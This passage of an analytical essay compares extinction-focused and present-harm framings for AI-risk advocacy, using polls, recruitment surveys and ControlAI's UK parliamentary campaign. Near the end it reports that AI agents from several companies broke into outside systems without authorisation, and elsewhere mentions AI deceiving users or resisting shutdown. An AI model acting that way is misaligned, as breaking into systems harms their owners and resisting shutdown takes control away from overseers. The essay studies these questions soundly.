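The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that the subject sounds like Hollywood. Focus groups are also too small to show how common a reaction is. The participants supported the proposed policies, including compulsory testing and a way to switch systems off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So the example changed what they believed, but may not have been necessary to win their support for the policies. Both larger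 message tests took place before July 2026, and extinction might rank higher if someone repeated them now.

### Is the public becoming more worried?

According to one summary of Seismic's research, public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on the same survey, write that concern has held steady at around 60%, so the two accounts can't both describe answers to the same question.

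Seismic ran its survey only once, in June 2025, so that survey alone cannot show a two-year fall. The 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll. Small differences in wording could account for much of the gap, since many people will say they are "concerned" about something without calling it likely or listing it among their main worries. The claim that concern is steady also relies on comparing different polls. In the first wave of *Americans On AI*, a 2026 tracker that uses a panel from NORC at the University of Chicago, 77% thought AI was already behaving in ways its developers did not intend, or was likely to. That question was about likelihood, and people can agree with it without fearing a takeover. There is no good evidence that concern about loss of control has halved or that it has grown.

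Polls that repeat the same question give a clearer picture of attitudes to AI in general. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* reports a poll that asked Americans to choose between a statement about AI's "significant risks" and one about its potential to improve life. The share who chose the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, while the share who chose the potential fell from about 52% to 43%. The examples of risk were job loss, loss of privacy and data abuse, so the trend mostly reflects concern about present harms.

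Young adults have changed their minds fastest. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Newswav's *Anxiety around AI is growing rapidly in the US, research shows* describes another Gallup poll, in which the share of Generation Z who feel angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year. If Social Change Lab is right that anger predicts action, the rise in anger matters more than the rise in disapproval.

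Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that by February 2026, most American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. The summer's incidents do not seem to have caused a sudden change. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an August survey in which 46% had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, almost the same as in late 2024. Democrats had become less confident and Republicans more so, but majorities of both still wanted strict regulation. Most people in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack, so it is unlikely to have shifted national opinion already.

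People can favour strict rules for AI without making them a priority, and still vote based on the price of food. In Seismic's survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

### Three hundred marchers and 1,800 signatures

Some campaigners point to what people have already done. In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London in the largest protest so far by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures, and the project was dropped. On this evidence, a local data centre seems to move more people to act than the risk of extinction does.

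Comparing the raw numbers is unfair because signing a petition takes a minute, while joining a march in London takes most of a day and perhaps a train fare. If one signer in twenty would also join a march, 1,800 signatures correspond to 90 marchers, and a petition would need 6,000 to match PauseAI's 300. The one-in-twenty rate is invented, but some adjustment of this kind is necessary. The petition is also one success picked from many local disputes, a lot of them unknown outside their area.

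Better evidence points in the same direction. By one count, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against data centres, and some towns have had to move public meetings outdoors because so many people came. Attending a meeting takes an evening, so it is closer to joining a march than to adding a signature. In Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), Deeda Seed of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, said the issue was agitating people "who have never taken a public stand on any issue before". Jessop (2026) reported in *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* that the environmental charity Global Action Plan coordinated two days of protests against data centres in Britain in the same month as the PauseAI march.

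It's less clear that people who oppose data centres are protesting about AI. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In a poll from RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job loss. Many of the same residents might object just as strongly to another industrial site with similar effects, such as an aluminium smelter.

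Data-centre campaigns also have advantages that have little to do with their subject. The people affected live near each other and may already know one another. They want one council to refuse one application, and they know when it will vote. PauseAI wants governments around the world to stop the development of the most powerful AI systems, and no single official could grant that. To find out how much of the difference comes from the subject, campaigners would have to campaign about extinction with an equally modest demand, such as asking one member of Parliament to support one amendment before a vote next month, and count how many constituents turned up.

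## Whom does each subject recruit?

A campaign against a data centre needs enough people to fill a town hall, but a research group may need only three new people a year. A message can therefore be the best way to find specialists even if it comes last with the general public, as extinction did in both message tests.

### Sixty interested students or three researchers

In a made-up example, a university group gives two talks, each to 200 students. A talk about lost jobs and concentrated power interests 60 students, and one of them becomes a researcher on catastrophic risk. A talk about an AI takeover interests only 10 students, but three of them become researchers on catastrophic risk.

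The jobs talk is six times as effective for collecting petition signatures, but the takeover talk is three times as effective for recruiting researchers. The takeover talk is also less work, because the organisers run reading groups for ten students instead of sixty.

Research on AI takeover means spending years on an abstract problem that may never have a clear answer, so a student who is gripped by it after an hour may be one of the few who would enjoy the job. The talk about jobs appeals to many students who care about employment but don't want to do technical research.

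But some of the three researchers might have joined the field anyway, since somebody who loves arguments about superintelligence could easily have found them on a blog. If two of the three would have joined without the takeover talk, it produced only one extra researcher, no more than the jobs talk did.

Chance is another problem. Even if both talks were equally good at producing researchers, four recruits would split at least three to one, in either direction, five times out of eight. A split of 15 to 5 after five talks of each kind would be harder to attribute to chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The group would then have to wait several years to find out which students had become researchers.

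No known study has introduced people to AI risk through either takeover or inequality and then recorded who joined the field and who stayed. Surveys cover how people entered the field and what they liked to read, but they are only indirect evidence about which introduction works better.

### How people found the field

The number of people working full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. It credits much of this growth to active recruitment and training, though 80,000 Hours is itself a recruiter.

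The most detailed recruitment data come from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs for effective altruists. Many effective altruists do not work on AI, but the movement has supplied much of the AI safety field's talent and money. Of the roughly 2,000 people who took part in 2024, 18% had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 16% from 80,000 Hours, and 13% from a book, article or blog post. Only about 8% had first heard of it from a local or university group, but 31% said a group had been important in getting them involved.

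About 45% of respondents first heard of the movement without any outreach, for instance when a friend mentioned it. This makes it more likely that some students at a takeover talk would have found the field anyway.

Personal contact also seems to matter for commitment. Among highly engaged respondents, 61% said it was important in getting them involved, compared with 27% of the less engaged. But committed people also meet more effective altruists, so this doesn't show that personal contact caused the commitment.

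Courses are the usual next step. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI suggested ways for applicants to build their skills. They most often mentioned BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship and the MATS Program, which pairs new researchers with experienced ones. But applicants to these programmes have usually heard about AI risk already, so a list of successful graduates would not show which subject first attracted them.

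Other studies of the path into the field have the same gap. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* found that most of the 61 course participants who answered planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, but this doesn't show what had brought them to the course. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills employers needed. *How to become an AI safety researcher* describes the careers of eleven researchers and warns about survivorship bias, since nobody who gave up is among them.

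Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* comes closest to testing whether subject matter affects recruitment. Respondents to a supplementary survey said whether they would still have got involved in effective altruism if it had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. While 57% thought they probably would have, 32% thought they probably wouldn't, so outreach on other subjects might not have recruited them.

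Even so, most respondents said the movement's principles had influenced them more than its specific causes. But all of the respondents had joined the movement, so the results leave out people who stayed away because they disliked its causes.

### What machine-learning researchers liked in 2022

The field may need experienced recruits more than it needs students. In one answer quoted from *Survey of AI safety*, a respondent said it was much more important to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations. Many such people already have careers in machine learning, and they may react to outreach differently from a 20-year-old.

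Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, asked 28 researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They picked the researchers at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences.

A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, did best overall. Gates's own talk and an article by Sam Bowman, another researcher, came next. Carlsmith's long philosophical report did worst, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra, although effective altruists tend to admire both. Participants complained about philosophy, speculation, and a focus on fear and existential risk. They wanted empirical evidence, and they wanted to hear from people who worked on AI.

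Commenters on the study gave good reasons to doubt that this result counts against opening with extinction when talking to machine-learning researchers. Steinhardt's posts barely mention existential risk, so readers may have liked them because they found less to disagree with. One commenter pointed out that an article with nothing to do with AI risk could have won. Gates's talk came joint second even though it was entirely about existential risk and alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), so the subject of extinction did not automatically put these researchers off.

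The authors' reputations may also have affected the ratings. A commenter suggested repeating the study with the names swapped, because readers may call an argument "speculative" when a stranger makes it and "thought-provoking" when someone they respect does. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted there would be time or money to test it.

Gates and Burns compared different ways of introducing AI safety, so their results do not show how readers would have rated an opening about inequality. They also measured what readers thought of a text, not whether it changed anyone's career. The ratings are still useful to a speaker who has already chosen to talk about takeover and is deciding how to present it to engineers.

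The researchers disliked speculation, but they probably weren't hostile to safety research. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier survey of 524 people who had published at leading conferences, found that a strong majority thought safety research should have higher priority. Speakers in 2022 had little of the evidence that Gates and Burns's participants wanted. The same researchers might be easier to interest since July's attack on Hugging Face.

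Commenters also disagreed about whether recruits need to care about extinction. Starting with a gentler argument might make researchers more receptive to the stronger one a year later, or it might leave them working on problems that do little to prevent a catastrophe. The answer depends on how much the technical work on the two subjects overlaps. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Adam Gleave said many of the technical problems in AI safety and AI ethics looked the same to him, and that stopping a language model from saying toxic things was a great test of whether researchers could align it. If he is right, someone who came to reduce present harms may do useful work on alignment without worrying about a takeover.

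### Recruiting people who like theory

A talk built on a long abstract argument tends to attract people who enjoy such arguments. Some of them will make excellent researchers, but a field full of such people may have predictable faults.

Nine of the 17 specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, particularly Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. Alex Turner, one of the nine, complained that people trusted loose analogies, didn't look for ways to test their theories, and underestimated how many claims had to be true at once. Evan Hubinger defended some of the early theoretical research, saying researchers then had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He thought the best work was now all empirical.

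Eight thought the field was too insular. Two criticised its dismissive treatment of AI ethics, two wanted more contact with universities, and two thought computer scientists and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines. Another two blamed jargon such as "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe), which can make newcomers feel they have walked into a cult.

Six thought the field communicated badly but disagreed on how. Four said some people pushed views too extreme or strange. David Krueger thought people were too afraid of phrases like "AI might take over", which he considered clear and good at getting attention.

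Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, suspected that the insularity was deliberate. She recalled people in AI safety complaining that too many newcomers were stupid or irrational and that the field was less fun than it used to be. A recruiter who felt that way might be pleased that an opening talk put most people off.

These interviews do not show that talk of takeover caused the field's faults. The specialists all accepted to some degree that AI might be an existential risk, so the interviewer heard from nobody who had rejected the idea and left. The risk of extinction also draws in people who are not theorists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes John Sherman, a Baltimore television producer who knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 *Time* article predicting that everyone on Earth would die. Sherman now runs an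 organisation that explains this risk to the general public.

### Who is missing?

In the 2024 EA Survey, 69% of respondents were men, 26% were women and 75% were white. Among those who named a university, about 30% had attended one ranked in the top 25. Transformer reports that women are also scarce in AI safety, particularly in technical roles. It describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office as mostly male and nearly all white.

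Transformer cites Seismic's 2025 research, which found that women are more than twice as concerned about AI as men. A lack of concern therefore doesn't explain why women are scarce in the field. The article suggests that part of the reason may be that the field often ranks social and economic problems below more abstract ones. If so, outreach that opens with jobs or inequality should bring in more women.

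The history of effective altruism is a rough test of whether talk of AI catastrophe drives women away. Global poverty was clearly the movement's top cause in 2015, and by 2024 AI risk ranked equally high. If the talk were driving women away, the proportion of men should have risen, but it has stayed roughly flat since 2018, slightly below its level in the earliest surveys. Other changes, such as greater efforts to recruit women, could have hidden an effect. Even so, the movement has always offered poverty as a cause and is still more than two-thirds male, so a change of subject is unlikely to be enough to close the gap.

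Women and men in the movement also don't disagree much about priorities. Elsey and Moss found that men leaned more towards longtermist causes in 2022, but Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found only a marginal association between being a man and giving those causes a larger share of resources. Moss's *EA Survey 2020* found no gender difference in support for longtermist causes among more engaged respondents. These figures can't settle the matter, because women put off by the subject are unlikely to have filled in the survey.

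The evidence that networks matter is better. In 2024, 25% of women and 15% of men had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew. Men were more likely to have found it through LessWrong or Astral Codex Ten, a popular blog (18% of men and 7% of women). If men mostly tell other men, a movement that grows through friends will stay mostly male whatever its members talk about.

Recruitment that doesn't depend on friends seems to reach different people. Among respondents who were not white, 22% had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours, compared with 13% of white respondents. Anyone can read the 80,000 Hours website without knowing an effective altruist. The large number of respondents from Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard is probably also partly due to extra outreach at those universities. A recruiter who wants a different audience might do better to give the same talk at a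 different university.

Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme that trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that people in the field rarely act without concrete proof that something will work. There is no such proof for diversifying the field, because nobody has yet made it much more diverse and measured the results.

### Criticism from poorer countries

Some writers from outside the richest countries object most sharply to abstract subjects. Okolo (2025) argued in *A new writing series*, published by the Brookings Institution, that the dominant discussion of AI safety mainly serves institutions in rich countries and often favours "abstract future scenarios" over harms to marginalised communities. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher, told China Daily that safety debates "chase future risks but ignore today's harms", and pointed to the rising seas that threaten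 Tuvalu.

Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) criticizes most international safety work for examining what powerful models can do, when many of the harms Africans experience come from how people deploy AI. Transformer gives the example of content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour.

Some of the apparent absence may therefore come from how people define the field. A Kenyan researcher who studies how this work affects moderators may consider her research AI safety, but a count limited to research on advanced models would leave her out.

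Some people in these countries do take an interest in catastrophic AI risk. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) considers how countries in the Global South could influence the governance of such risks. Okolo herself mentions local groups in Cape Town and Colombia, and the ILINA Program, which runs seminars and fellowships for early-career African safety researchers.

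She also reports that African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences. Most AI research has nothing to do with extinction, so talk of extinction can't be the main reason for this. Okolo's recommendations point to more basic obstacles, including a lack of access to infrastructure, training and money. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, Kenya's Philip Thigo complained that conversations about safety structurally excluded countries in the Global South. A more familiar subject won't help a student in Nairobi who has no access to computing power or funded positions.

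### People who leave and people who never move

A speaker who opens with extinction may lose listeners who would have joined because of present harms, while one who opens with present harms may keep those listeners, but they may never take up catastrophic risk. Suppose the invented jobs talk also led eight students to work on present harms, in addition to its one researcher on catastrophic risk. If two of the eight (25%) later moved to catastrophic risk, the jobs talk would break even with the takeover talk, at three catastrophic-risk researchers each.

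| | Opening with extinction | Opening with present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Who is lost to work on catastrophic risk | People who would have joined over present harms and moved later | People who stay with present harms |
| Evidence that the loss is real | Almost a third of effective altruists doubt they would have joined without their favoured causes | Less engaged effective altruists still favour causes that help people now |
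| Main gap in the evidence | Nobody has counted the people who left | Surveys miss people who quit |

Effective altruists change causes fairly often. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of respondents had changed their focus since joining, and 54% of those had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. This second group is about 23% of all respondents, close to the break-even rate in the example. *Have EA priorities changed over time?* reports that most newcomers in the 2017 survey arrived with an interest in poverty. Among respondents the survey could track over time, 20% raised AI to a top or near-top priority and only 4% lowered it from that level.

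These figures probably overstate how easily people recruited through concern about present harms would switch causes. People who joined to fight poverty and disliked the growing emphasis on AI may have left and stopped answering surveys. Elsey and Moss acknowledge that changes in who responds could explain part of the trend. In 2024, highly engaged respondents gave 39% of resources to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among the less engaged. Involvement may have changed people's minds, or people who disagreed may have stayed less involved.

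Effective altruists also hear arguments about AI risk from their friends, at conferences and online. A recruit who takes a job checking lending software for bias may hear them much less often, and her colleagues may think they are nonsense. Roytburg and Miller found little collaboration between safety and ethics researchers, so an academic who studies bias may not hear these arguments much either.

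Only a recruiter who ranks catastrophe far above present harms would count the eight students as a loss. Whether it is fair to recruit them in the hope that they will move is a separate question.

A university group that gives two talks a year is too small to measure either loss. A large online course could do it by asking on the application form which concern made people apply, then contacting all applicants again two years later, including those it rejected and those who dropped out.

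## Which subject makes the speaker credible, and with whom?

Few listeners can check an argument about advanced AI themselves, so they also judge the speaker. They may want to know whether scientists agree, who pays the speaker, and whether earlier warnings came true. Audiences weigh the answers differently, and a subject that makes someone sound serious in Parliament may not do so at a conference on algorithmic discrimination.

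### Asking politicians to sign the word "extinction"

The best evidence on policymakers comes from Britain. In late 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, began asking parliamentarians to support a short statement. The statement opens by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

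ControlAI first showed the statement to some MPs and parliamentary staff, who predicted that nobody would sign it because it used the word "extinction". García Martínez (2026), who runs ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, admits in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes believed them. By February 2026, more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed.

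García Martínez held over 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, including 140 introductory briefings. Parliamentarians attended all but 14 of these briefings, which were with staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because early signatories had no colleagues to point to if anyone mocked them. The number of signatories then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, and supporters then began introducing ControlAI to other politicians.

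She found that a politician's party affected a meeting less than whether the politician had a background in computer science or an interest in problems that require countries to cooperate, such as the environment. Many politicians were surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist being shut down. One interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then she has tried to suggest practical steps earlier in the conversation.

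ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories by May 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza and co-author, 2026) reports that about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. That rate excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting began. Even if all of ControlAI's roughly 160 meetings had been with new people, the rate would account for only about 78 signatures, so nearly 50 politicians must have signed without being persuaded in a meeting.

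Almost one in two is a high success rate, but politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who never reply. Signatories also commit to less than the statement's first sentence suggests. They accept that certain experts have given a warning, which is true, but don't have to share the experts' fear. They do endorse the claim that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. The signatures therefore show that many politicians will publicly sign a statement that mentions extinction, but not how many of them expect it.

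The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, gained about 45 a year. But Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion on climate change, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began.

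According to the assessment, ControlAI had a harder task because its subject was so new. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI. The point is reasonable, but both co-authors belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, a conflict of interest they disclose.

None of the eight campaigns was about AI, so the comparison can't show whether extinction works better with politicians than another AI risk would. Three capable people who spent sixteen months briefing parliamentarians about deepfakes or concentrated power might have collected 60 signatures or 300. ControlAI has shown that opening with extinction does not ruin a speaker's credibility in Parliament, though many people there had expected it to.

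### From signatures to decisions

ControlAI's supporters have since proposed laws. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs backed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems shut down in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. In September he introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, that would make developing superintelligence a crime.

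More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), though it was still considering narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

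The bill described in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* is about national security more than extinction. Its definition covers systems that could seriously damage Britain's security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" the relevant human authorities. Legislators are used to judging threats of this kind, and they can support it without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. The bill also covers several AI systems acting together, so supporters don't have to believe in a single dominant AI.

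On November 30 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He said the government's AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he will make control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20.

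10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his view to conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. ControlAI may also have influenced him, since the 70 parliamentarians had asked him to use the G20 presidency in September. But he asked for an international agreement on human control and outside checks on developers, which falls well short of a ban. A year of questions from ControlAI's supporters may have prepared ministers for the conversations with the institute and the companies, but so did a summer of alarming news.

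Other politicians reached similar policies by arguing from economic growth. In November a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, starts from an estimate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's argument that businesses will adopt AI with more confidence if they know somebody has checked it. A speaker who cares about takeover could support almost everything the committee wants without using either of the usual openings, takeover or inequality.

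This may be useful while ministers are undecided. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address. The committee's proposals, such as compulsory incident reports and whistleblower protection, would help with more than one of those risks.

### Scientists after 2023

ControlAI could cite scientists in its first sentence because of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on modern AI, signed it. Before then, a scientist who mentioned extinction could easily look eccentric. Afterwards, a civil servant who had never read Bostrom could justify a meeting on the subject by citing some of the most respected people in the field.

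The single sentence attracted so many signatures partly because it gave no probability, date or mechanism for people to disagree about. Somebody who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it alongside somebody who feared a rogue superintelligence. It is good evidence that serious scientists worry about extinction, but it gives no particular support to the scenario of a single dominant AI.

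Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has long argued that language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will not lead to human-level intelligence. Even if he is right, a later technology could prove dangerous, so his view is mainly a reason to expect the danger later. Thorstad, by contrast, doubts the intelligence explosion itself.

A speaker who tells computer scientists that "the experts agree" will lose credibility with anyone who knows that Yann LeCun disagrees. Saying that many leading researchers are worried and some think the worry is mistaken is less dramatic, but nobody in the audience can refute it by naming one dissenter.

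Employees of AI companies have since added their own warnings. More than 1,100 signed a letter asking for ways to pace AI development. Others have supported a bill in the United States Congress to ban superintelligence. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself. He called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

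Employees know more than most outsiders about how their companies work, and they take a risk by criticising an employer in public. But 1,100 people are a small minority of those who work at AI firms, and someone can want a way to slow down while thinking catastrophe is unlikely.

### AlgorithmWatch's position

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, set out its disagreement in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus of debate, and objects to the reasoning that often comes with that focus.

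They object first to treating AGI as inevitable. People who assume it is coming ask only how to make it share human values, not whether companies should build it or who should decide. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying his company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

Loi and his colleagues also object to calculations in which a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by an almost endless number of future people, outweighs any harm to people alive today. The 1% comes from expert opinion about something that has never happened, whereas anyone can check the odds of a coin toss by tossing the coin many times. Such calculations also leave out whatever is hard to count. A violation of someone's dignity has no obvious place in a sum of lives saved, and they believe that benefits elsewhere can't simply cancel it.

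They suggest that human rights violations could also lead to disaster by weakening democracies, which then fail to cooperate against existential threats. They call this about as plausible a path to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI, and think it gets far less attention because it is harder to model.

Parts of this criticism fail. ControlAI wouldn't campaign for a ban on superintelligence if it thought superintelligence was inevitable. Many advocates no longer appeal to future generations and count only people alive now. Loi and colleagues also rely on the kind of judgement they criticise, because "comparably plausible" is a subjective estimate about something that has never happened. Their point about false precision still applies to anyone who presents a guess of 10% as a measurement.

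A speaker who hopes to work with AlgorithmWatch has good reason to leave out the expected-value argument that extinction outweighs everything else. Its staff already accept that powerful models carry long-term risks. They want impact assessments, investigations of working conditions, and rules that companies have to follow, and the extinction argument would confirm their suspicions about the field.

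### Is the warning an advertisement?

AlgorithmWatch also makes a version of the common charge that talk of extinction helps AI companies. The simplest version is that a product dangerous enough to end the world must also be powerful enough to be worth buying. Loi and colleagues argue instead that worrying about extinction costs a company nothing today, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. In their account, the company can pay for safety research and look responsible while avoiding blame for manipulating its users.

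The company heads who signed the 2023 statement went on building more powerful systems, which fits the charge that such warnings are marketing. The charge fits the campaigners badly, because they are asking for penalties that no company would seek as marketing. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an American bill under which a court could dissolve a company that broke the ban, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

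The industry's own lobbying makes it unlikely that campaigners for a ban are working on its behalf, but it doesn't rule out that executives' warnings are self-serving. García Martínez says that technology companies and investors were raising up to $200 million to unseat American politicians who seemed too unfriendly to AI development. In Britain, the industry had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI over five quarters, while ControlAI had about one, by lgonza's count. However, a company that liked vague warnings and disliked binding rules would behave the same way.

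A warning can be true even if it benefits the person giving it. Alarm companies profit from fear of burglary, but burglaries do happen. The charge of self-interest is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from executives, and to ask what each speaker wants done. A warning is more credible when the speaker follows it with a demand for independent inspections than with a product launch.

The charge of promoting AI companies may apply better to claims about jobs. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. An employer may hear that as a sales pitch, even though it is a threat to a junior accountant. A speaker who repeats it in a talk about inequality is also promoting the company's product.

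### Public distrust, and who pays the speaker

Americans seem unwilling to leave AI to the companies. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if this slows development, including almost 80% of Republicans. Wiblin hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants such rules himself. He guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against the Republicans in November's congressional elections.

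Distrust of AI companies makes their executives less credible, which may be why the Hugging Face attack worked better than executives' warnings in Engagious' focus groups. Someone who distrusts OpenAI may doubt Altman's predictions but readily believe that his company lost control of its own software. ControlAI's opening sentence relies partly on company heads, so it may work better in Parliament than on a leaflet.

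The public may also distrust the people giving the warnings. Effective altruism has paid for much of the work on AI risk, and its reputation suffered when a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its largest donors, of fraud in 2023. Loi and colleagues also describe its political connections. In 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

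Outside organisations fund many fellowships in Washington. This example shows access to a senator, but not that the access changed anything he did. It can still look bad to a voter who first hears about it from a hostile journalist. The field's links to AI companies cause similar trouble, because its members helped found some of the companies they now want governments to restrain.

Changing the subject to inequality wouldn't remove these ties, and might make them more awkward. A speaker who warns about the power of a few rich people while taking money from Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from one billionaire couple, should expect questions about the funding. The speaker may have a good answer, but it will sound better if they have already mentioned the funding themselves.

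### What the incidents of 2026 can support

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their AI systems accessed outside computers without authorisation. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face and four other online services, Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations, and one of Meta's models hacked another company. In September the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a health department website, which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called "obviously unacceptable".

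These cases weaken the old contrast between abstract future risks and concrete present ones, because a speaker can now discuss loss of control using events that the companies have admitted, with named victims and dates. Campaigners for accountability can also use the cases, even if they have no interest in takeover. If a company's software breaks into a public website, they can ask who is liable and why no law required the company to report it.

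Some campaigners have gone much further. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who runs ControlAI, mentions the agents that broke into Hugging Face and then describes swarms of AI systems that could overpower governments. Several steps are missing between the break-ins and that outcome. People discovered the break-ins, and no system used one to gain lasting control of anything important. Meta's model had internet access only because somebody had misconfigured a test, which is evidence of careless testing as much as of a powerful AI. None of the incidents is evidence that one AI could get ahead of all the others and rule alone, though Miotti's scenario doesn't require that.

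Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that AI systems will take over. She would put the chance of break-ins like these at 95% if a takeover were coming and 50% if it weren't, since careless companies could cause them anyway. After hearing about the incidents, she should raise her estimate to (0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.50), or about 9%. That is a large change for one summer's news, but she would still think a takeover unlikely. If she had expected break-ins in either case, her estimate should hardly change.

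Politicians have drawn different conclusions from the same year's events. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the incidents as the reason for his American bill, while also attacking "Big Tech oligarchs". President Trump continued to reject international rules.

### When present harms turn out smaller

Speakers often choose present harms because they seem safer to talk about. The harms are real, but people can check figures about them, and some well-known figures have been wrong. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compared the water a planned data centre in Chile would use with what the local population uses. A confusion over units made her figure about a thousand times too high. She corrected it after the blogger Andy Masley pointed out the error, but by then critics of the campaign against data centres had a strong example to cite.

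A correct figure can also mislead. The Oxford Internet Institute estimates that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day, which sounds enormous but is about as much as 1,200 American homes use, at roughly 300 gallons each. That could be a serious problem for a small town in a drought and a minor one for a large city beside a river. If a speaker gives only the first figure, someone in the audience may bring up the household comparison.

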